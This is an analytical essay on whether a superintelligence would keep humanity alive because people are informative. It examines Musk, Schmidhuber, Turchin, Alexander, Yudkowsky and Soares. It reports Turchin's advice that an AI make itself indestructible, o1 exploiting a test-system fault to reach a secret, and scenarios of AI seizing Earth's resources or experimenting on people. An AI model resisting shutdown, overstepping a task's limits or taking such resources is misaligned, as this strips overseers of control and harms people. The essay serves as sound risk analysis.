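A small error in a simulation's starting point can become a large one. When one snooker ball hits another, an error in aim grows by a factor of roughly the distance the ball travels divided by its radius. *Newton's Snooker Challenge*, a university lecture note, applies this to the gravity of a 100-kilogram referee. Standing a couple of metres away, he would pull a ball about a billionth of a metre off course in one second. If the balls have a radius of 3 centimetres and travel 60 centimetres between collisions, each collision makes the error 20 times larger. After five collisions it is about 3 millimetres. After six it is more than 6 centimetres, which is wider than a ball, so the next collision may not happen.

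According to Dekan, predicting a billiard ball's path requires accounting for a bystander's gravity by the ninth collision, and for every particle in the universe by the fifty-sixth. These figures come from calculations by the physicist Michael Berry, as Nassim Taleb retells them in *The Black Swan*. Anecdote's *The billiard ball example* (2007) reproduces the passage. Taleb's retelling may have mixed two results. According to Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*, bystanders matter after six or seven collisions, and Berry's figure of about sixty collisions for the effect of a single electron was for molecules in a gas.

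The details don't affect Dekan's point, which is the best part of his argument. With these numbers, measuring the balls a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by fewer than five collisions. Extra intelligence wouldn't help much either, since the mechanics are already well understood. If people are this sensitive to small differences, a simulation of a particular woman would soon stop matching her, and the AI would have to observe her to know what she had done. But the same is true of a snooker table, and few people would expect a superintelligence to preserve one to learn from it.

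### When a rough model is enough

People who need to know about complicated things usually settle for less than full detail. *Prediction* (2010) uses the example of the air in an office. Nobody can say where a molecule will be after a few collisions, but physics still works because physicists ask for approximate answers, such as the temperature.

Irreducible processes can be predictable in the same way. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to find rough versions of the 256 simplest rules for rows of cells. One of them, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld treated each group of three neighbouring cells as one large cell, which counted as on only if all three were on, and they looked at the row only at every third step. The large cells followed a very simple rule, under which solid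 blocks shrink from both ends until they vanish.

They found rough versions of 240 of the rules. Rule 30 was one of the 16 failures, and they didn't know whether the reason was a lack of computing power or something deeper. Their result for rule 110, the only one of the 256 with a proof of irreducibility, is less impressive than it sounds, because the rough version tracks whether a certain pattern of five cells appears, and after the start it never does. So some features of an irreducible process can be predictable, but they may not be the features anyone cares about.

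Dekan anticipates this objection. He accepts that a rough model of people would be enough for routine tasks, and that crowd statistics would be enough for some others, but he says a small invention or a cultural shift could make the forecast wrong. Suppose a million passengers each have a 5% chance of staying at home tomorrow. If they decide independently, the number who stay will almost certainly be within 700 of 50,000, although nobody can say which passengers they will be. If a popular singer announces a free concert, the forecast could be wrong by hundreds of thousands.

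Dekan is right that one person's decision can ruin a forecast about a million people. But the bus company cares about the concert because it runs buses. Similarly, an AI would need to know about an unexpected strike if it relied on human factories, but if it had its own, it could fail to predict human affairs without any loss. Unpredictability guarantees that people will have something new to tell the AI, but not that the information will be worth anything to it.

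### Digits of pi and things made to be interesting

The first reply under the essay makes a similar point with the digits of pi. The only way to know more digits is to keep computing them, so by Dekan's reasoning an AI that wanted to learn as much as possible would build ever larger computers to find them, and might even use the atoms in our bodies. The commenter objects that the argument proves too much and doesn't establish which kinds of learning should come first.

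Dekan answered that an AI must value learning about increasingly complex things in order to become superintelligent, so it would rather study humanity than pi. He is right that pi is simple in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short program can print any number of its digits. But a long enough series of coin tosses is more complex in that sense than all of humanity, so an AI guided by that measure would spend its time on coin tosses instead of people. Dekan presumably means something closer to learnable structure, which Finzi and colleagues' epiplexity is meant to measure. People might well score highly on that, but so might oceans or other AIs. His claim about what a superintelligence must value is also doubtful, since a system can become good at studying complex things because it was trained to, while valuing something else.

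Another commenter objected that a mind able to create new things has little reason to study whatever happens to exist. The commenter argued that no superintelligence designed people to be informative, so the AI could make something better for almost any purpose, except those that refer to humanity or the past.

This reply seems mostly right, but it may overstate how much an AI would learn from its own creations. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) discusses a simulator of financial crises. A risk model, which estimates possible losses, can learn from the simulator how crises unfold if it has to discover the patterns itself. If it has the simulator's code, it may have almost nothing left to learn from the crises. An AI would know the code of anything it had programmed. The results could still surprise it, just as a game's inventor can be surprised by how people play it, but it does not have the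 code for people.

### Calibrating a simulation

A simulation of people depends on accurate settings. A model of bus passengers, for instance, needs a number for how much they dislike waiting. The AI could calibrate that number by watching people choose between a slow bus that has arrived and a fast one that hasn't, and adjusting it until simulated passengers make the same choices. A third commenter agreed with Dekan that an AI would need some real people for calibration, but added that it would no longer need them once the simulation was accurate.

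Dekan doubted that an AI could ever successfully calibrate a simulation of humanity. If he means a simulation that matches every real person indefinitely, the snooker-ball example supports his claim. But a model of passengers can be well calibrated without predicting what any one passenger will do, just as a good model of dice doesn't predict the next throw.

A later comment in the thread gives Dekan some support by pointing out that even a working simulation has to be checked against the original. Old records could provide some of that check. For example, the AI could calibrate its simulation on records up to 2030 and test it against those from 2031. Records are much less useful for checking how people would react to something entirely new, because nobody has reacted to it yet. Living people can also answer questions that nobody has thought to ask before. If an AI suspected that some childhood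 smell affects how adults choose their friends, it would probably find little about this in the archives, but it could ask people or run an experiment.

The main advantage of living people over records is that the AI can ask them new questions. This advantage lasts as long as the AI has new questions about people, which depends on why it wants to know about them.

### Studying its own origins

The commenter who brought up calibration thought an AI would use simulated people to predict other AIs it might meet in space, and the civilizations that built them. The LessWrong reader who expected superintelligences to study their own origins had the same purpose in mind.

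Most of the evidence about an AI's origins would be in records: early programs, laboratory emails, history books, fossils, DNA. Someone born in 2200 wouldn't have seen any of it happen. Living people would still be examples of the kind of creature that builds AIs, and the AI could test how they behave in situations that history never produced. But they would have grown up in a world with a superintelligence in it, and might not behave much like people who had never seen one.

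All of humanity is also only one example of a civilization. Suppose an AI wants to know how ready intelligent creatures are, on average, to attack strangers, and that half of the variance in this trait is between planets and half between individuals on the same planet. The AI's typical error would be only 29% smaller if it studied all eight billion humans than if it studied one chosen at random, because everyone on Earth shares whatever is peculiar to Earth. The AI would learn as much about the average from one human and one alien as from the whole human race. It has no alien to study, but it could let artificial creatures evolve in many different simulated worlds. These might be a better guide than more humans, provided that the worlds weren't all peculiar in the same way.

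### Whether the supply runs out

Suppose a library has a million books and gets a thousand new ones a year, and an AI can read a million books a week. In its first week the AI reads everything. After that it can read only about 19 a week, because that is how many arrive. A faster reader would finish the old books sooner but wouldn't get any more new ones. In the same way, a superintelligence might quickly learn everything people already know, and from then on its learning would depend on how fast people produced something new.

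Much of what they produced would also be predictable from what came before. Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks AIs lose interest in what they already understand.

Where the AI is estimating something that doesn't change, the value of watching more people falls quickly. Suppose the harm from an error is proportional to its square. After *n* independent observations the expected harm is *c*/*n*, where *c* is the harm expected after a single observation. One more observation reduces it by

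*c*/*n* − *c*/(*n* + 1) = *c* / (*n*(*n* + 1))

Observing one more person is worth about a hundredth of *c* after 10 people have been observed, and about a millionth of *c* after 1,000. If people's tastes keep changing, though, old observations go out of date, and the value of a new one settles at some level above zero. That level depends on how fast tastes change and how much the AI's decisions depend on them.

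The reader who wanted AIs to study their origins spoke of people remaining informative for billions of years, while someone who disagreed with him thought one generation would provide more than enough data. Neither offered a calculation. The shorter estimate seems closer for general facts about human nature, which change slowly, but data from one generation wouldn't include the new ideas of later ones.

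The AI in the library would need only about 12 seconds a week to keep up with the new books, so it would have little reason to stop reading them as long as someone else supported the authors.

### Simulations that might be people

Simulating people could also raise a moral problem, which Dekan takes from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. In the novel, some questions can be answered only by simulating individuals in so much detail that each has a personality. The narrator reasons that these individuals must hope and suffer too if they are to react as real people would. Switching off the simulation at the end of the experiment would then amount to killing everyone in it. Dekan connects this with Bostrom's term "mind crime", which covers mistreating or destroying conscious beings inside a computer.

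Philosophers disagree about whether such beings could be conscious. Some think consciousness depends on how a system processes information, so they would expect a detailed enough simulation of a brain to be conscious. Others think it depends on the brain's biology, so they would expect a simulated person to feel nothing, just as a simulated storm gets nothing wet. On either view, a simulated bus passenger that consists of three numbers is not conscious, and switching it off would not harm it.

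The risk therefore grows with the simulation's detail. A rough simulation is probably harmless, but it leaves out much of what an AI could learn from real people. A simulation that leaves out almost nothing might replace living people with other people, who would be easier to copy, restart and delete. An AI that simulated a city of a million people a thousand times to see how often something happened might have created a billion people. Saving each run would address Dekan's separate worry that deletion destroys useful data, but it is hard to say whether storing people forever is any kinder than deleting them.

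None of this would restrain an AI that didn't care about the people it simulated. The commenter who wrote about calibration warned that people who survived inside simulations could suffer on a large scale, and that people would have lost control of their future in any case.

Another proposal in the thread removes any doubt about consciousness by using real people. An AI could fill thousands of planets with people living ordinary lives. They wouldn't know that the sky was fake beyond a certain distance, just as the hero of *The Truman Show* doesn't know that his home town is a television set.

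## Whether having something to learn would lead a superintelligence to keep people alive

An AI that filled planets with people in order to study them would be keeping them alive for what it could learn, though not in a way that many of them would choose. Some people hope for a better version, in which a superintelligence lets humanity live freely because people are worth learning from. Their argument has five premises:

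1. People have something to teach the AI.
2. The AI wants to learn it.
3. No substitute source would supply it using fewer resources.
4. The AI can learn it only if people are alive and free.
5. All of this stays true.

Each premise can be false even when the ones before it are true. Suppose a power company wants to build on a pond where a rare frog lives, and the frog's skin contains an unknown antibiotic. The company may have no interest in medicine. If it is interested, its chemists may be able to get the antibiotic from a museum specimen. If only living frogs produce it, the company can keep some in tanks and drain the pond. If the frogs produce it only in the wild, the company may delay building until its chemists learn to make the antibiotic themselves.

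An argument with this many steps can be weaker than it seems. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33%. Even if a premise were false, an AI might spare people for some other reason, such as kindness.

### Musk's curious AI

Elon Musk made the best-known version of the argument when he introduced his company xAI in July 2023. He said the safest AI would be as curious and truth-seeking as possible, because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", as Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (2023). He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together were probably less interesting than people.

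He explained his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said an AI that wants to understand the universe has to be curious, including about where humanity will go. He argued that killing everyone would free material for only a tiny number of extra robots relative to those it already had, all of them identical to the existing ones, and "you would then lose the information associated with humanity".

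Patel asked why an AI would find people more interesting than whatever else it could make out of their atoms. He also pointed out that people are trying to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees spread. Musk replied that people are more interesting than rocks, and that people have set up protected areas for chimpanzees although they could have exterminated them. When Patel pressed him on why a truth-seeking AI would care about people, Musk said these were "only probabilities".

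The comparison with rocks is too easy, because a superintelligence could do much more with the Earth than turn it into rocks. It wouldn't have to make identical robots either, and Patel suggested that it might make a million different kinds. People do protect some chimpanzees, but the species is endangered, largely because other people hunt them and clear their forests. The reserves exist not only because scientists want to study chimpanzees but also because some people care about them.

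Musk repeated the argument in an interview with Walter Isaacson, recorded in August 2026 and broadcast in October. He said that a superintelligence might have little interest in controlling us, just as people don't usually interfere with chimpanzees in a forest, and that a curious one might prefer to see humanity keep developing and reach other planets, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言：未来AI看人类就像看黑猩猩* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also expected AI to control itself, and thought AI and robots would be able to do everything better than people can, according to TRT Haber's *Musk, gelecekte yapay zekanın kendi kendini kontrol edeceğini söyledi*. If he is right about that, an AI would not need human work, so its interest in people would have to be enough reason to keep them alive.

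Musk doesn't seem to rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, xAI's chatbot, to expand human consciousness. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports that he said in an interview with Tablet magazine that he wanted to build American values such as freedom of thought into AI. An AI that had really adopted those values would have a reason to let people live freely even if it found them boring.

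### Schmidhuber on how interest ends

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber also expects AIs to be interested in people, at least at first. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that as long as they didn't understand life and civilisation, they would be "super interested in us and their origins". He has worked on artificial curiosity for decades, and his theory explains why an AI might find people fascinating and why it might later lose interest.

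He described the theory in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Juergen Schmidhuber*. A learner that finds a pattern in its observations can describe them more briefly, and a curious machine gets a reward for each improvement. Suppose a video of falling apples takes a million binary digits to store. Once the machine notices that all the apples speed up in the same way, it can predict most of each frame and needs only 300,000 digits. Its reward is the 700,000 it saved. It gets no reward for watching the same video again, because it has no more digits to save, or for watching pure static, which has no pattern to find.

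A machine like this would study people as long as it kept finding new patterns in what they did. In the same interview, Schmidhuber said that AIs would lose interest in life once they understood it, as anyone does with things they understand. Other AIs, he said, would then be their most interesting source of information. He expects most AIs to move into space, where there is far more sunlight than on Earth, and to have little to do with people.

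Schmidhuber's AIs would therefore keep people alive to learn from them, but only at first. After that, people would survive because the AIs had gone elsewhere and had no reason to harm them. He compares us to frogs, which we have no wish to exterminate even though we are much smarter than they are. He also grants that people have wiped out many species by accident. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because a superintelligence could do the same to us without wishing us harm.

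### Turchin's message to the AI itself

In *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, tries to persuade the AI directly. He assumes that an AI trying to improve itself will read what people have written about AI, and he gives it around forty reasons not to kill us. Many of them rely on the chance that it is living in a simulation that tests how it treats people, but several concern what people know or might turn out to be good for.

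He writes that each person contains a lot of unique information that would be almost impossible to reconstruct. An AI that has only begun to improve itself can't know what uses it will later find for people. It can spare them now and still kill them later, but it can't undo killing them. He also suggests that the AI might one day trade information about people with alien AIs.

Turchin then estimates the resources needed to keep people alive. He allows ten tons of material per person for a home in space, or about 100 billion tons for everyone. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much and makes up about half of the easily reached solid material in the inner solar system. Housing everyone would therefore take less than one part in 100 billion of that material. He thinks the energy and computing needed would also be small.

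By that figure, people would need little, but the AI would also have to decide how much they were worth. Turchin guesses that people are about 1% as useful as all the resources the AI could have, but he gives no calculation. He admits that he is comparing two very small quantities. A young AI might also want to kill people for fear that they would switch it off, and he thinks this fear would influence it far more than any wish for their atoms. He advises the AI to make itself impossible to destroy, which would leave it no need to kill anyone.

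Turchin's point about unique information also gives the AI less reason to keep people alive than it first appears to. By his own estimate, a few milligrams of computing material could store the information about humanity, and a space base weighing several thousand tons could house a small group of people. Leaving the whole Earth alone would use the most resources. An AI that accepted his reasoning might scan everyone and keep the scans. Turchin seems to anticipate this, because he asks an AI that must kill us to do it reversibly, by freezing our brains or at least scanning them. He estimates about a 1% chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer.

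### What an AI might do with people it found interesting

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". He thought a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He also thought it might decide it could learn more efficiently by dissecting a few thousand people and then running simulations than by leaving society intact.

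Alexander also doubted that an AI's interest would last. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to other experiments, including tests of how long rats would struggle before they drowned. He suggested that after a thousand years of studying human flourishing, an AI might find intelligent lizards more interesting.

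Musk could reply that captive people don't behave like free ones, just as a biologist can't learn how wolves hunt by watching them in a cage. An AI that wanted to know how free people live would have to leave some people free. This is a good reply, but the AI might need only one free city, and it might be just as curious about how people behave in a famine.

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the position of people useful to a superintelligence with that of chickens. People have no more efficient way to make eggs than to have hens lay them, which has kept an enormous number of chickens alive. But many live in terrible conditions, because farms can produce more eggs that way. Farmers have also bred chickens to lay faster and grow more meat, and some now have breasts so heavy that they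 can't walk.

An AI that valued people only as a source of knowledge might do something similar. It could house them in as little space as possible and breed the ones that taught it most. Turchin's message includes a Reddit user's comment that AIs might keep people as livestock that produced information, though the commenter imagined a pleasant shelter. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that farm conditions improve when somebody with influence cares about the chickens, not just about getting eggs.

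How well the comparison with caged hens holds depends on what the AI wants to learn. Hens still lay eggs in cages, but frightened people lie, and people who have never made a choice can't show how they would choose. If the AI wanted honest opinions or new ideas, treating people well might be the best way to get them. If it wanted to know how the human immune system works, it wouldn't have that reason to treat them well.

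### Learning without curiosity

Musk's argument also requires the AI to be curious. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could do everything that curiosity does for people without valuing discovery for its own sake. It could estimate the value of information and investigate whenever the estimate was high enough.

Someone might object that an AI like this would miss discoveries whose value nobody could foresee, such as treasure found by digging up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could notice how often such digging has turned up something valuable and do the right amount of it. For example, it might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but check discoloured ground only when this took little effort.

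They also expect an AI's investigations to end. In their example, an AI wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to use. It might use up one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, until further improvements became tiny, and then use the rest to make the best one over and over. An AI that studied people as part of such a search could do so thoroughly and still finish.

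This is plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares call it only the most likely outcome. They allow that language models might come to value some of their methods of learning for their own sake, much as people did. They think an AI with a drive like curiosity might well replace it with something more efficient. But they also argue that an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes would refuse to change its goals, because changing them would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have a reason to keep that value, and they allow for this in a footnote to their essay.

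An AI that did love discovery might still prefer to study something other than people. Yudkowsky raised this objection with Schmidhuber at a 2009 conference. According to *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, Schmidhuber had proposed building AIs with the single goal of finding simple explanations for everything they observed. Yudkowsky answered that such an AI could build huge numbers of devices that turn a short secret number into a long, random-looking sequence and then reveal the number. Each device would present a mystery and then a very simple explanation for it, millions of times faster than people could.

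An AI that had only that goal wouldn't find this pointless, though most people would. The objection seems right about a machine rewarded for any improvement in its descriptions, whatever they describe. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the objection to interest in general, arguing that an AI that wanted fascinating minds to study could build ones it found more fascinating than ours.

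### What the critics assume about an AI's goals

The claim that an AI could find something better to study than humans is strongest when any source of the right kind will do. A scholar who wants to know how Rome governed its provinces can't learn that from an invented empire, however intricate. Similarly, an AI that wanted to know how humans turned out could learn that only from them or from records of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is very unlikely to care about its own history in this way. Even if it did, they say, it might preserve human brains or a digital file instead of letting people live.

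Part of the disagreement is about how likely developers are to give an AI the goals they want. Alexander thinks Musk couldn't produce a safely curious AI by rewarding curious behaviour, because many different goals lead to the same behaviour in training. An AI that had learned to want exact knowledge of every atom in the solar system might seem admirably curious while it explored ruined cities and distant moons. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because there would then be nothing left in it to know. An AI that was curious only about existing things might stop people from having children, because children would make its subject more complicated.

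*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It, describes what happened after xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that xAI couldn't reliably get the behaviour it wanted at the time, but much weaker evidence about the goals of a superintelligence. The chatbot's behaviour came from imitating people, so it gives little support to the idea that an AI's goals would have nothing to do with us.

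Whether an AI would keep people alive to learn from them also depends on how far it would push its goals. If it wanted only a moderate amount of knowledge, people wouldn't be in danger just because something else could teach it more. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that companies won't settle for AIs that stop early. In his example, a company whose AI went off to live in the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another.

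He cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1 as an early sign. The software that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start because of a fault. o1 found another fault in the test system and used it to start the software and get the secret from it. This shows that training on hard problems can make an AI very persistent at a task someone has given it, but not that the AI has ambitions of its own, let alone unlimited ones. His worry would still apply if just one AI had unlimited ambitions and the others couldn't stop it.

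### Trading knowledge

People might also survive by selling the AI what they know. According to the economic theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI needs one minute to diagnose a patient and two minutes to find out what is wrong with a pump in a distant village. The villagers need 100 hours of study to make the diagnosis and four hours to examine the pump. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up two diagnoses for every pump it examines, while the villagers give up only a twenty-fifth of a diagnosis. If the AI trades one diagnosis for one pump report, it spends one minute instead of two, and the villagers spend four hours instead of 100.

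The theory doesn't determine how the parties share the gains, as Econlib points out. The AI could demand 20 reports for each diagnosis, and the villagers would still be better off, working 80 hours instead of 100.

Katja Grace (2023) argues that people don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. She is responding to sceptics, who often say that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with people because people don't trade with ants. Grace thinks ants could do a lot for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, or telling us that a foundation was rotting or that there was smoke inside a wall. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, so she guesses that $5 worth of sugar would be enough to hire them to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. We can't get these services by force, because all we can do to ants is kill them and take their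 dirt and crumbs.

An AI could talk to us, whereas we can't talk to ants. It wouldn't have to share all its ideas for this to be useful, since even being able to tell ants "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful to us. Grace's argument works particularly well for knowledge in people's heads, which can be harder to seize than land because a prisoner can refuse to answer or make something up. The argument is weaker when the AI could get the knowledge with microphones or brain scanners instead. Grace concedes that people will eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if we could talk to them, though she thinks this may happen long after AI becomes very powerful.

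The reply is that the theory of comparative advantage only compares trading with leaving each other alone, while a stronger party, such as the AI, could also take what the other side has. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still do useful work after cars arrived. Their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate, and many were sent to the glue factory. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the same example. Yudkowsky also mentions the European settlement of America, where the land could be worth more to the newcomers than the labour of the people who lived on it. Europeans and Native Americans traded a great deal, for instance in furs, but this didn't stop the settlers from taking most of the land.

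In the pump example, each trade saves the AI one minute, and the villagers need fields, water and sunlight. Trading with them would be better for the AI than ignoring them. But taking their fields would be better still if the AI could use them to generate electricity worth more to it than all the minutes it saves by trading.

### When being worth something isn't enough

Suppose people yield 10 units of information for every 4 units of resources they use, and scientific instruments yield 30 for the same 4. The AI has only 4 units of resources and wants as much information as possible, all of it equally useful. People are valuable to it, since idle resources would yield nothing. But the instruments would yield 20 units more, so the AI takes the resources from people and gives them to the instruments. An AI could agree with Musk that humanity is more interesting than rocks and still make this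 choice.

More resources might change the result. Suppose a second set of instruments would yield only 15 units of information, because the AI would already have made the easiest discoveries with the first, and a third would yield 5. With 8 units of resources, the AI would build two sets. With 12, it would also keep the people, because they would yield 10 units of information and a third set only 5. But if it could always design new instruments that yielded 30, it would never keep the people, however many resources it had.

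Musk and Yudkowsky disagree mainly on this point. When Musk says that a few more identical robots would be less interesting than humanity, he assumes that the AI's other uses for resources quickly become less worthwhile. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to keep finding uses for them. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares leaving that much for us to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault giving away $77 of his $170 billion, and notes that Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. Nor could someone get the $77 by selling him a biscuit, even if it were worth that much to him, because he could buy one for less elsewhere.

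The comparison shows that wealth alone doesn't make anyone generous, but not that the AI would have a better use for the last two-billionth of the sunlight, which depends on its goals. Yudkowsky agrees that sparing us would take very little if the AI wanted to. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone, which is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

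Uncertainty can also save people in the example. Suppose the AI thinks people might turn out to know or do something that makes them worth 500 units, and that otherwise they will be worth 10. If it has only the original 4 units of resources, it should keep them as long as the chance of this is more than about 4%, because their expected value is then higher than the instruments' 30. If the chance is 1%, their expected value is only about 15, so it should choose the instruments.

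This is Turchin's argument about irreversible choices with numbers added, and it is probably the best reason for an AI to wait if it cares only about learning. The argument is strongest early on, because as the AI learned more about people, it would become surer of what they could teach it, and the chance of a great surprise would usually shrink. The AI would also have to consider that forests and oceans might surprise it. And if it could bring people back from frozen brains or scans, it could give their resources to the instruments and still be able to learn from them later.

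Finally, the AI might care about people. Suppose it values their living freely at some number of units, in addition to what it learns from them. With only 4 units of resources, it will keep people rather than choose the instruments if that number is more than 20. If people had nothing to teach it, the number would have to be more than 30. What people can teach the AI therefore affects whether it keeps them only if the number is between 20 and 30.

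If the AI has plenty of resources and its other projects are yielding less and less, much less concern would be enough to keep people alive. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on free people getting what they want. Their "top guess" is that this hope is an illusion. The AI's other preferences might lead it to edit people into something it liked better. It might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone's destruction, or count worms as people and build a paradise for them.

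They describe these as examples, not predictions. In some, an AI wants people to get what they want but makes little effort to find out what that is. An AI that cared about people in the way they would hope could ask them whether they wanted to be edited, and would have to keep asking as they changed their minds. It would then have a lasting reason to learn from living people, but only because it already cared what happened to them.
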